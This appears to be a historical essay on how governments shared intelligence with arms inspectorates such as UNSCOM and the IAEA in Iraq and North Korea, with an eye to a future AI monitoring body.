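# Providing national intelligence to international inspectors: UNSCOM, the IAEA and what an AI monitoring body could learn

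## Why inspectors need intelligence and why states hesitate to give it

An arms inspectorate is an international body that sends officials into a country to check whether it is keeping its obligations about weapons. Since 1991, inspectorates in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran have relied in part on secrets that other governments' intelligence agencies chose to give them. Inspectors outside the nuclear field may need the same help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for treaties on artificial intelligence, counts voluntary tips from intelligence agencies among the main ways nuclear inspectors learn of secret facilities.

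James Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes the strengths of inspectorates and intelligence agencies as complementary. States regard an inspectorate as legitimate, so it can go to a site, verify what the state has declared there, and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. An intelligence agency lacks that legitimacy, but it is more flexible and better able to find the first signs of hidden activity, which an inspectorate can then investigate. Acton concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but necessary for verification, and that it should become more common and less controversial. Making it less controversial is difficult because an inspectorate's great advantage is its legitimacy, which the use of secret information puts at risk.

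### The three inspectorates

States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by treaty in 1957. Its inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using declarations, inspections and analysis known together as safeguards. The IAEA Statute provides for a Director General, who heads the staff and answers to a Board of Governors drawn from the member states. The agency reports every year to the UN General Assembly, and to the Security Council when a question falls within the Council's competence. Each state's agreement with the agency determines where inspectors may go. They regularly visit declared nuclear facilities to measure material and compare it with the state's accounts. Where a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, they also visit certain non-nuclear sites, such as those next to nuclear facilities.

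After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991, provided for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect them and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. UNSCOM was a subordinate organ of the Council and reported to it. Its teams could go to any site that Iraq declared or that UNSCOM itself designated. UNSCOM also designated the additional sites for the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

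Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and a year later the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Secretary-General appointed its Executive Chairman with the Council's approval, and the chairman reported to the Council every three months. UNMOVIC's teams had a right to "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, equipment, records and vehicles, and to people under the Iraqi government's authority (United Nations, 1999). In November 2002, *Resolution 1441 (2002)* ended the special procedures for eight presidential sites and let inspectors interview people in private, outside Iraq if the inspectors chose. UNMOVIC inspected from that month until March 2003.

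Even rights of entry as wide as these are of little use to an inspector who does not know which building to enter. UNSCOM's resident missile inspectors kept a list of some 80 sites and made about 350 inspections a year, according to the reports attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). UNSCOM had designed this monitoring to stop Iraq from using declared facilities for prohibited work, and it reasoned that any such work would then have to happen elsewhere. So as inspectors get better at watching declared sites, more of the remaining risk lies at sites they do not know about.

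Inspectors can also be wrong for years without knowing it. In August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal left Iraq, and UNSCOM received a large cache of documents as a result. It then had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council, most of which relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

### What states can pass on

A provider is a state that passes intelligence to an inspectorate. The intelligence may be photographs, recordings, a person's account or invoices, and what an inspector can do with it depends a good deal on the type.

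A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the Iraqi inspections in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999). It found that images from satellites and aircraft can give powerful indications of prohibited activity and supply reference data for a visit, but did not think they could replace the visit. An image can show a building, a new road or a row of lorries, and roughly when they appeared, but not what people do inside the building. This matters more for some weapons than for others. The panel noted that biological agents need only simple equipment, generally of a kind that also has civilian uses, and a plant that makes them may look ordinary from above. Even a clear picture of a missile may not show whether it is prohibited. Iraq declared a range of 149 kilometres for its Samoud missile, one kilometre under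 the limit, and UNSCOM observed that no technological boundary separates missiles under the limit from those over it.

Intercepted communications can reveal things that cameras can't record, such as an order to move equipment before inspectors arrive. But they are fragmentary, and the speakers may be vague or mistaken, or may suspect that someone is listening. A conversation about an object also doesn't prove that the object exists. A defector can fill in many of these gaps by explaining what a building was for and who worked there, but the account depends on the defector's memory and position, and on what he or she hopes to gain.

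Procurement records, such as orders and export licences, show what a state bought abroad, when and from whom. UNSCOM wanted them to check Iraq's declarations about its foreign purchases, and in January 1999 it was still waiting for answers from some governments. Such records do not show what happened to the goods after delivery. Most of the items on UNSCOM's missile watch list could be used for both permitted and prohibited missile work, and many could be used in other industries.

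Documents from inside a programme can be the most telling evidence. During an inspection in July 1998, UNSCOM found Iraq's own record of the special munitions it had used in the 1980s. According to the record, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which undermined the starting point for counting what remained. Inspectors found that record themselves, but when a foreign government gives them a copy of a document, they need to authenticate it, by checking that it is what the provider says it is, and corroborate it with evidence that does not depend on the same source. Genuine documents can still mislead if others are left out. UNSCOM judged that the cache of August 1995 contained only selected categories of documents and that Iraq had kept the rest.

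Most intelligence therefore reaches inspectors as a lead, and they still have to establish the facts. In May 1994, according to an IAEA chronology, member states told the agency that Iraq had invested significant resources in enriching uranium with lasers. The inspection mission that began on 22 August included an investigation of that work.

### The provider's dilemma and the inspectorate's

A government that knows of a violation often wants others to know of it too. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that it is deterred because disclosure may also expose its sources and methods, the people and techniques it used to obtain the information.

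This can happen without any leak. Suppose a provider tells an inspectorate that a certain warehouse holds centrifuge parts, and the inspectors drive straight there. The inspected state now knows that someone had found out about the parts. If only six people knew what the warehouse held, the state has a short list of suspects. If the parts were outdoors for only one afternoon, it has learned something about when a satellite passes overhead.

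Leaks are also a danger. The IAEA's Director General has to consider geographical breadth when recruiting, so the people who handle a provider's file may include citizens of states that the provider does not trust. The provider can remove the details that would reveal its source and share the rest, which is known as sanitised intelligence. But an inspector may need those same details, such as the date of a photograph or the name at the foot of a memorandum, to judge whether to believe it.

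Some of the reluctance has more to do with embarrassment. Information about Iraq's purchases could reflect badly on the countries whose firms had made the sales, and the Washington Institute reported that most governments at first hesitated to give it to UNSCOM. They came to trust the commission as it proved discreet. The Amorim panel told the UN Security Council that states are likely to share more with an inspectorate when they have more confidence in its security. But if a government withholds what it knows, the violation continues, and if it later acts alone on that information, it must ask everyone else to take its word.

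Inspectorates also face risks whether they accept intelligence or not. An inspectorate that refuses it may give a clean report to a state that is cheating. Accepting it may help uncover the violation, but it lets the provider influence where the inspectorate inspects and can make the inspectorate seem like the provider's instrument. The few states with good satellites and listening services have allies and adversaries. Even an inspectorate that handles every tip scrupulously could spend most of its effort on the adversaries, because nobody sends it tips about the allies. Carnegie and Carson, who favour giving international bodies the means to protect secrets, acknowledge that this gives informed states "a subtle form of influence".

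The inspected state cannot answer evidence that it is not allowed to see, and the inspectorate cannot show it that evidence without betraying the provider's trust. This raises a question of fairness, and it can also weaken the state's cooperation. The Amorim panel listed what inspectors in Iraq would need from the Iraqi side, including unobstructed access, documents, and interviews without interference. A state that can plausibly describe the inspectors as somebody else's agents has a ready excuse for withholding all of it. The panel saw advantages in the UN and the IAEA being able to draw independent conclusions from overhead imagery. That would make them less dependent on providers for imagery, but not for intercepts or information from defectors.

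### What the law permits

Acton notes that arms control agreements generally allow states to share intelligence with inspectorates. The agreements differ in what they expect of states that provide it and in which information they accept.

Article VIII.A of the IAEA Statute provides that each member "should make available such information as would, in the judgement of the ...", help the agency. This wording is very broad, since it does not restrict the kind of information or how the member obtained it. But it uses "should", whereas the next paragraph, on scientific results that members obtain with the agency's assistance, uses "shall". It also lets each member decide what to hand over and what to keep.

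Still, the wording does not suit secret intelligence well. Article VIII.C requires the agency to "assemble and make available in an accessible form" whatever it receives under paragraph A, which, read literally, would mean circulating its providers' secrets. Article VII.F, however, forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their duties, subject to their responsibilities to the agency.

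For Iraq, permission to share intelligence came from the Security Council, whose requests grew stronger over the years. Intelligence played a part from the start, when the Council expressed concern in the preamble to Resolution 687 at "reports in the hands of Member States" about Iraqi attempts to acquire nuclear materials. *Security Council resolution 699 (1991)* encouraged "the maximum assistance, in cash and in kind, from all Member States", and later that year the Council made a similar appeal for the long-term monitoring plans, but neither appeal mentioned intelligence. In 1996, *Resolution 1051* made the request specific: states were to report any information they had about attempts to supply Iraq with prohibited items. By January 1999, UNSCOM was describing the provision of relevant information by states as "required of them by the Security Council".

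Resolution 1441 has the plainest wording. It requested all states to give UNMOVIC and the IAEA "any information related to prohibited programmes" and to recommend sites to inspect and people to interview, so a state could openly propose a target. The inspectorates had to report the results to the Council, so a state with a seat there would learn what its tip had produced, as would the other members.

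The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has a narrower rule. Article IV allows a state that suspects another of a secret nuclear test to request an on-site inspection, but the request must be based on information from the treaty's own monitoring stations, "any relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or both. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that national technical means are a state's own verification assets, including satellites. The state must also have obtained the information in a way "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A request can therefore be based on a satellite image but not on a defector's story alone, although any state may send in additional information about the event before the treaty's Executive Council decides.

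The accusing state also has to identify itself. The Director-General passes its request to the accused state within six hours and to all the other parties within 24, and the accused state then has up to 72 hours to explain itself. A state that abuses the right to request inspections may lose it for a time. The procedure suits a provider willing to accuse another state in its own name, while Article VIII.A allows for one that would rather not. No state has yet used the test-ban procedure, because on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty enters into force, and it has not.

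### False, selective, or spying

Critics of an inspectorate's use of intelligence tend to treat three charges as one, though they need different answers. The simplest charge is that the information is false because someone forged the document, misread the photograph or invented the story. The answer is to authenticate and corroborate the information, and an inspectorate can do much of this itself if the provider has left in enough detail.

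Critics may also accuse a provider of choosing its information to serve a policy. Even if every item is genuine, they can object to what the provider held back, when it decided to speak, and which countries it never mentions. Proving a document authentic does not answer this complaint, which is almost bound to arise because Article VIII.A leaves each member to judge what to share. The Amorim panel wanted inspectors to assess information strictly on "its credibility and relevance to the mandate". That is a sound rule for weighing the information inspectors receive, but it cannot supply what providers withhold. To get that, an inspectorate needs providers with differing interests and some means of finding things out for itself.

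The charge of spying is that inspectors, or people working under their cover, collect information for the purposes of a state that supplies them with intelligence. They may do so even if every tip the inspectorate received was accurate and fairly chosen. In early 1999, reports described the involvement of US intelligence agencies in UNSCOM's activities, which the Arms Control Association thought might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. According to the Inter Press Service, US officials acknowledged that intelligence agents working within UNSCOM had planted listening devices in Iraq, and UN sources said the devices had gathered information unrelated to disarmament.

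The remedies for that problem are rules about who the inspectors work for and where their findings go, since better evidence would not solve it. The Amorim panel recommended that intelligence flow to the inspectorate but that findings not flow back. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel also wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Iraq's complaint about spying had substance, but it did not make Iraq's declarations more accurate. UNSCOM told the UN Security Council that Iraq itself had acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures in order to keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities.

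## UNSCOM's first years: intelligence used to find Iraq's hidden weapons, 1991–1995

Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat who had chaired the negotiations on a chemical weapons ban, took charge of UNSCOM in 1991 expecting a short technical job. By his account in Ekeus and Krasno (1998), *Yale-UN Oral History*, he had allowed six months for it. Resolution 687 seemed to give Iraq a strong reason to cooperate, because the ban on its oil exports would end once the Security Council agreed that the weapons were gone. In a later *Yale-UN Oral History* interview, Ekeus (2000) valued those exports at 15 to 20 billion dollars a year. He recruited weapons scientists who could check a declaration quickly.

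The declarations turned out to be false. In May 1991 Ekeus went with the first chemical team to Al-Muthanna, Iraq's largest chemical weapons plant, and saw the ashes of papers that the Iraqis had burned just before the visit. He later estimated, in Ekeus and Krasno's second interview (1998) for the *Yale-UN Oral History*, that Iraq had at first declared about a quarter of its missile programme and none of its biological and nuclear weapons programmes. He put the declared share of the chemical weapons programme at 60 per cent at one point and 75 per cent at another. Iraq left out the nerve agent VX altogether. The percentages are rough, but Iraq's own documents and admissions later confirmed that it had hidden its biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

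Inspectors now had to look for what Iraq had left out of its declarations. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how they moved from verifying declarations to "investigation and forensic analysis", above all in the biological field. UNSCOM was badly prepared for this work. Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, recalls in Ritter and Sutterlin (1998), *Yale-UN Oral History*, that it had no way to collect information from many sources and use it to choose places to search. He joined in September 1991 to help develop that ability.

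### How intelligence reached the inspectors

Early on, Ekeus wrote to governments to ask what they knew. He remembered that only the United States answered at first, while Ritter remembered about 35 replies, including a three-page memorandum from Israel with very basic estimates. Ekeus found that much of the early material was carefully packaged and that providers often hoped to steer UNSCOM in a particular direction.

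Ritter's new Information Assessment Unit, at UN headquarters in New York, received this material, stored it securely and did simple analysis for the officers who planned inspections. It also identified gaps that an inspection might fill. The unit could compare a provider's tip with what UNSCOM had learned in Iraq, so a name that a defector mentioned in passing might mean more to its analysts than to the agency that had questioned him.

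UNSCOM's most regular supply of intelligence came from the U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft that began flying for it in August 1991. The pilot was American but formally under UNSCOM's command, which Ekeus thought would protect him from execution as a spy if Iraq shot him down. UNSCOM chose the targets and sent them to the US State Department, which passed them to the Defense Department. The aircraft flew from Taif in Saudi Arabia once or twice a week. UNSCOM told Iraq a few days ahead when and where it would cross the border, but not its route or targets. After each flight, the film went to Washington, where American photo interpreters studied it, and UNSCOM received prints and a written report.

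Analysts looked for oddities such as a double fence around a remote factory or new ventilation on a roof. UNSCOM could then send a helicopter to take closer photographs. Ekeus estimated that about 90 per cent of these closer looks showed innocent civilian activity.

American officials shared satellite images on stricter terms, showing them to selected inspectors and then taking them back. Much of this happened at Gateway, an office in Bahrain that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had set up for secure briefings, where a team could see pictures only hours old. At first the Americans let only their own nationals see the images. According to Ritter and Sutterlin, UNSCOM's staff rebelled, and Russian and French inspectors later saw them too. The United States also forbade inspectors to carry U-2 photographs into Iraq. Some chief inspectors, including Ritter, took them anyway,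 because the maps and line drawings they had instead were not good enough for finding the site.

Defectors could describe what went on inside a building, but many could not find it on a map. One might remember turning left off a road, but not whether the drive from there was 200 metres or a thousand.

Expertise was also scarce, because Ekeus could find nuclear weapons designers only in the states that had nuclear weapons, and China would not lend any. Each inspector agreed in writing to report only to the chairman, but David Kay, an American who led several of the early nuclear inspections, conceded to the Los Angeles Times that teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies (*U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*).

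For a no-notice visit, only the chairman, the mission planner and the chief inspector knew the target for certain. The team assembled and trained in Bahrain, where the chief inspector could take them to Gateway for a briefing. The rest of the team then flew to Baghdad without knowing which site they would inspect. Iraqi minders accompanied the convoy when it set out in the morning. Each time the convoy passed a junction, the Iraqis could stand down the sites on the other road and warn those ahead. The chief inspector waited until the team reached the gate to name the site and hand out pictures or drawings of it.

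Information also went back to the providers. In Kay and Sutterlin's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay said that, on Ekeus's instructions, he used Gateway for debriefing after missions because he wanted better intelligence the next time. In 1992, he and others had told the Los Angeles Times that the relationship was one-way, apart from the borrowed technicians. Ritter's description of Gateway supports Kay's 2000 account. The debriefings made practical sense, but the Amorim panel recommended against exactly this practice in 1999.

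### The calutrons and the nuclear documents, 1991

The first important tip concerned objects that Iraq seemed to be hiding. The United States could say where they were but not what they were. Shortly before the first nuclear inspectors arrived, American photo interpreters saw the Iraqis burying material beside the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, and assumed they were clearing up after the bombing. As the inspectors left, the Iraqis began digging it up. One interpreter recognised the unusual shapes from a bombed site that no one had thought was nuclear.

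Kay went to Baghdad in June 1991 with the second nuclear team. He wanted to show Iraqi officials the photographs, but Washington refused. As the inspectors had expected, the officials then said they could not help without knowing what the team was talking about. The IAEA also routinely gave at least 24 hours' notice, which left the Iraqis time to move the objects.

After several days of this, Kay stopped giving notice. American intelligence had traced the objects to another camp, and he told his minders only that he was going "toward" a base the team had already tried to inspect. His directions put the landmarks on the wrong side of the road, and the interpreters had assured him the camp had no back exit. The commander refused him entry but let three inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw lorries leaving by the back.

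Other members of the team drove after the convoy of more than 85 vehicles and photographed its load while Iraqi guards fired shots. The convoy was carrying calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate out the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The Los Angeles Times described discs 12 feet across and magnets weighing 40 tons. The United States had used the method in its first bomb programme and abandoned it as inefficient. The scientist who ran Iraq's programme later told inspectors that he had expected nobody to look for it.

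Satellites had led the team to the calutrons, but the inspectors identified them and took photographs that Ekeus could show to the Security Council. Iraq's ambassador told the Council that the lorries carried agricultural equipment. Three or four weeks later the inspectors found the convoy's load and confirmed that it was calutrons.

In September defectors told UNSCOM where in central Baghdad the government was hiding documents on its nuclear work. Ekeus and Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, hesitated because they thought a raid might endanger the team. Kay's inspectors went in without warning and found what Ekeus and Krasno call "a huge amount of documents", including drawings of a weapon design and data on enrichment. Iraqi officials took some of the papers by force, detained the team for four days and later returned only part of what they had taken. Because the proof came from Iraq's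 own files, it did not depend on whether anyone believed the defectors.

### Money, staff and pictures from a few states

UNSCOM had no regular UN budget. According to Ekeus and Krasno, the United States blocked UN financing, so the Secretary-General lent the commission a couple of million dollars and Ekeus had to raise the rest. He asked Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany for help, and received about $60 million from Iraqi assets that the United States had frozen. At one stage he signed six-month contracts with only two months' money left. He still came to value the arrangement because it kept the General Assembly and the UN Secretariat from attaching conditions to his budget and recruitment, though it left him dependent on the governments that gave the money.

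Governments also lent UNSCOM almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors and paid their salaries, a practice that UNMOVIC later abandoned. The UN paid Ritter until February 1994, but when he returned in July 1995 to run UNSCOM's cooperation with Israeli intelligence, the US Department of Defense paid him. Every six months, UNSCOM had to ask Washington to extend his contract. Ritter said that the important posts on inspection teams tended to go to Americans and Britons because their governments had the best experts and were willing to lend them. That may well be true, but these appointments gave two of Iraq's recent enemies a large part in running the inspections.

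The United States also paid for the U-2 and at first interpreted all its pictures. UNSCOM later brought in photo interpreters from other countries and also persuaded the Americans to hand over the film. By 1995 UNSCOM was dissatisfied with American analysis, which concentrated on fixed sites while Iraq was moving equipment by lorry. With American approval, it began taking film to Israel.

Israel had wanted to help for some time. According to Ritter and Sutterlin, it had sent information to Washington for UNSCOM, but the information piled up there because American rules forbade passing on another country's intelligence without confirmation from American sources. Ekeus had been wary of direct contact with Israel because he feared what would happen if it became known. The new arrangement gave UNSCOM a second opinion on the pictures, but it came from a country that Iraq had fired missiles at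 in 1991.

### The first accusations of spying

Iraq began accusing inspectors of spying in 1991. That September, while the Iraqis were detaining Kay's team, its members reported their findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent, and the UN later apologised for the direct report to the Americans. The inspectors had given their findings to a single government, which their undertakings forbade unless the chairman agreed, but the call did not prove that Kay worked for the CIA.

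On 5 July 1992 Iraq barred inspectors from the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where UNSCOM's analysts believed it was hiding missile parts and weapons documents. The inspectors watched the exits while the authorities organised hostile demonstrations. Iraqi officials claimed that the two American team leaders were CIA agents who had come to bring down Saddam Hussein.

At a closed meeting of the Security Council, the American delegate removed a warning of "serious consequences" from the Council's statement. Aziz later told Ekeus that Iraq knew about this and saw no reason to let the inspectors in. When attackers with knives began threatening the inspectors, Ekeus withdrew them. The United States then prepared to bomb the building, and Iraq accepted an inspection by Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, none of them from countries that had fought in the Gulf War.

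The team found no papers of any kind in the ministry. Ekeus and Krasno treat this as vindication, since a working ministry should have some. It is good evidence that the Iraqis had cleared the building, but not that they had removed weapons documents. Iraq had also learned that an accusation of spying could help it change who was on a team.

UNSCOM's secrecy did not help it answer the charge of spying. It would not discuss the backgrounds of its roughly 900 experts, partly to protect them and their families, and Kay thought this silence confirmed what people already suspected. The evidence from these years shows borrowed intelligence staff and regular debriefings, but not a plot to overthrow Iraq's government. UNSCOM's eavesdropping later gave the charge of spying more substance.

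### The biological programme and Kamel's defection, 1995

In 1991 Iraq admitted only to biological weapons research at one site, Salman Pak. It described another, Al Hakam, as a plant for vaccines or for protein made by micro-organisms. Inspectors first went to Al Hakam in September 1991, and a laboratory found no biological weapons agents in their samples. They returned in each of the next three years. The site was isolated, had bunker-like buildings and air defences, and made little economic sense. But the inspectors judged its weak safety precautions by the standards of richer countries and concluded that nobody could be producing dangerous germs there.

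Information about purchases broke the deadlock. *Examples of lessons learned*, an appendix to a UN history of the inspections, records that inspectors obtained data showing large, unexplained imports of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. The appendix does not say who provided the data. In July 1995, under pressure from the inspectors, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents at Al Hakam.

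Inspectors also had other evidence about the plant. They had seen cages apparently meant for large animals, and had learned that Iraq had imported costly air filters. When Ekeus asked for the building's drawings, the part showing the ventilation system was missing. From the purchasing data, inspectors had a discrepancy that Iraq could not explain.

When UNSCOM found that a firm had supplied Iraq, it told only the government concerned and resisted demands from the US Congress to publish the names, to keep the trust of governments that gave it such information. According to the Washington Institute, the commission compared what Iraq had acquired or produced with what it had used or destroyed, to see what was missing. Kay and Sutterlin explain that invoices were so useful in this work because Iraqi officials tended to admit to the amount they thought inspectors already knew about, so an invoice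 with a different figure could catch them out.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan. His defection prompted Iraq to lead UNSCOM's inspectors to a cache of documents, which showed how far work on a nuclear warhead had gone and where it had taken place. Iraq also admitted making biological agents at two civilian sites, a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and a research centre at Fudaliyah. UNSCOM acknowledged in a report, which Türk and van Walsum (1999) circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999*, that prohibited activities had continued even under its monitoring.

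Inspectors had uncovered most of Iraq's nuclear programme by mid-1992, and Iraq admitted production for its biological programme at Al Hakam a month before Kamel left. For both programmes, these dates refute the frequent claim by Iraq's ambassador to the UN that the commission had found nothing for itself. UNSCOM had also found a secret programme to produce Scud-type missiles. By 1995 it had evidence that Iraq had done much more extensive work on VX than it had declared. Over the whole VX investigation, UNSCOM used purchasing records, documents, interviews, defectors and chemical samples.

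Intelligence deserves most of the credit for the nuclear finds of 1991, because without satellite pictures and defectors the inspectors would not have known where to go. Supplier records and repeated inspections did more than intelligence to expose Al Hakam, and Iraq itself had declared much of the chemical arsenal that UNSCOM destroyed. Some of the intelligence was also wrong or incomplete. During the Gulf War, military planners mistook the nuclear site at Al-Atheer for an unfinished building project and bombed its cafeteria instead of its main building. The United States did not know where Iraq had moved its reactor fuel until Iraqi officials took inspectors to it.

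Both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors missed the biological weapons work at Al Dawrah. UN teams visited the plant from September 1991 and saw that its equipment could produce biological agents. But because Iraq had not altered the plant's original design, they concluded that it was a legitimate vaccine factory, and they took no samples there before 1995.

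## The IAEA starts to accept intelligence: North Korea and the reforms of the 1990s

UNSCOM could follow a tip to any building in Iraq because the Security Council had authorized it to. The IAEA's inspectors worked under much narrower rules in other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and a model agreement of 1971 sets out how. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010) that, in practice, inspectors checked what a state had declared and paid little attention to what it might have left out. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. At Tuwaitha, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory but did secret work in other buildings on the site. A state could also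 build a nuclear plant almost to completion without telling the agency, because it did not have to provide design information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

The agreement did give the agency one stronger power, the special inspection. If the agency judged a state's information inadequate, it could ask to see further records and places, and the Board of Governors could demand access without delay. But a request implied that the agency suspected the state, so officials avoided making one. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities.

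Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that member states tacitly relied on national intelligence services to find any secret programme and tell the agency where it was. Nobody told the agency about Iraq's programme, even in 1990, when governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, perhaps because a purchase does not identify a site. At least one government did suspect Tarmiya, where Iraq had installed calutrons, but the agency would probably have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection there. Even after the war, the first inspection team's briefing had the right site but the wrong technology, since it told the team to look for centrifuges at Tarmiya.

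The tips that led inspectors to Iraq's equipment and documents in 1991 persuaded Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, that ordinary safeguards needed such help too. He told the Security Council and the Board that the agency had to use all the information it could get, including third-party information, its term for information from neither the inspected state nor its own inspections. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, which it expected to be rare, and to obtain additional information and visit additional locations. The summary of this decision in the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) does not mention intelligence. A British government answer in Hansard (1992) confirms that the right extended to places states had not declared.

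Some members read the decision more narrowly. In a Board record quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), Brazil denied that the Board had made it a general principle to check whether declarations were complete. Brazil argued that the Board had done so only for the first inventories of two countries, and that any further duty needed a new agreement. States raised similar objections years later, when they disputed how the agency should weigh all its information about a country.

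### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the agency a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The facilities included a small reactor at Yongbyon and a large, nearly finished plant that North Korea called a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The plant was built for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium there, from damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990.

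Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers had handled plutonium, to collect traces of earlier work. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match, but these samples did not. The mismatch was evidence of plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that it had not shown, and the analyses suggested several operations. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the two materials to gloves from different pairs, with the other two gloves missing. He could not say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

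Blix said that mistakes in declarations were common and that the agency usually cleared them up. North Korea had also voluntarily let inspectors take the surface samples. Demetrius Perricos, who worked on the inspections, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the North Koreans did not know what the agency could learn from the samples. Inspectors had only recently begun to use the technique, in Iraq. The agency could hardly expect to surprise another state in the same way.

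### The two suspected waste sites

Blix said these mismatches made the agency "much interested" in third-party information about possible waste sites at Yongbyon. Samples of the waste could help show how much plutonium North Korea had made. Waste is also harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram produced about 200 cubic metres of waste.

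In September 1992 North Korea allowed agency officials to visit two suspected sites briefly. They concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work and stopped pursuing it. At the other, their hosts showed them what they described as a one-storey building, with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden.

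Pictures from that autumn showed another site being buried. The North Koreans had also erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Pictures from before the work began still showed the original site. Its layout resembled that of a waste store the agency knew at Tuwaitha. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) likens it to stores that the Soviet Union had helped its clients build for a type of research reactor it supplied.

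The pictures came from the United States. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it believed that North Korea might have removed up to a full load of fuel from the reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. Blix first asked for an informal visit to the building and the buried site, thinking North Korea would accept this more easily than a special inspection. North Korea refused. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives North Korea's two objections, that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had sought at an undeclared site.

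The Board took up the request later that month, in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards data. Agency staff explained the inconsistencies and showed the American pictures. Perricos remembers this as the first such presentation to the Board about a particular state. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the Board's members as "stunned to silence". On 25 February the Board called on North Korea, without a vote, to open both sites, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

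The agency's own samples made the American pictures much easier to accept. Inspectors had collected plutonium and waste at a plant that North Korea had chosen to show them, and the two did not match. Even a Board member who distrusted American intelligence had to explain that mismatch, and the pictures suggested where the missing waste might be. Without the samples, the Board would have had only images of a building and some new landscaping, and one government's explanation of them. Blix made a similar argument when he told the Board that staff looking for the missing waste could not ignore information about where it might be.

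Even here, the agency still relied partly on intelligence services, since only they had previously used this kind of particle analysis. The samples also could not prove that the two sites held the missing waste, and inspectors could establish that only by going there.

### North Korea's refusal

On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It accused agency officials of relying on "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. It argued that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States" and lead to demands to open one military site after another. It also accused the agency of double standards for ignoring American nuclear weapons in South Korea and tolerating nuclear ambitions in Japan and South Korea. Four days later the minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, complained that the agency had told other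 states about the inconsistencies without North Korea's agreement.

The charge of fabrication was weak. It did not explain the plutonium measurements, and North Korea could have refuted the intelligence by letting inspectors take samples. Blix had offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets as long as they did not make the inspection less effective.

North Korea's fear of espionage is harder to dismiss. The United States, which provided the intelligence, was a military enemy with a seat on the Board that would receive the results. The complaint about double standards also had some force, because the United States chose which countries it supplied pictures of.

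On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council, which could not make the country comply. Talks between the United States and North Korea then produced the Agreed Framework of 1994, which froze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision. The agency had used intelligence to identify the sites it needed to see, but it could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

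### What the Additional Protocol changed

The work was much easier in South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991, because the government was willing to cooperate. It let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples. They investigated a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba site. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues think the agency's questions contributed to that decision.

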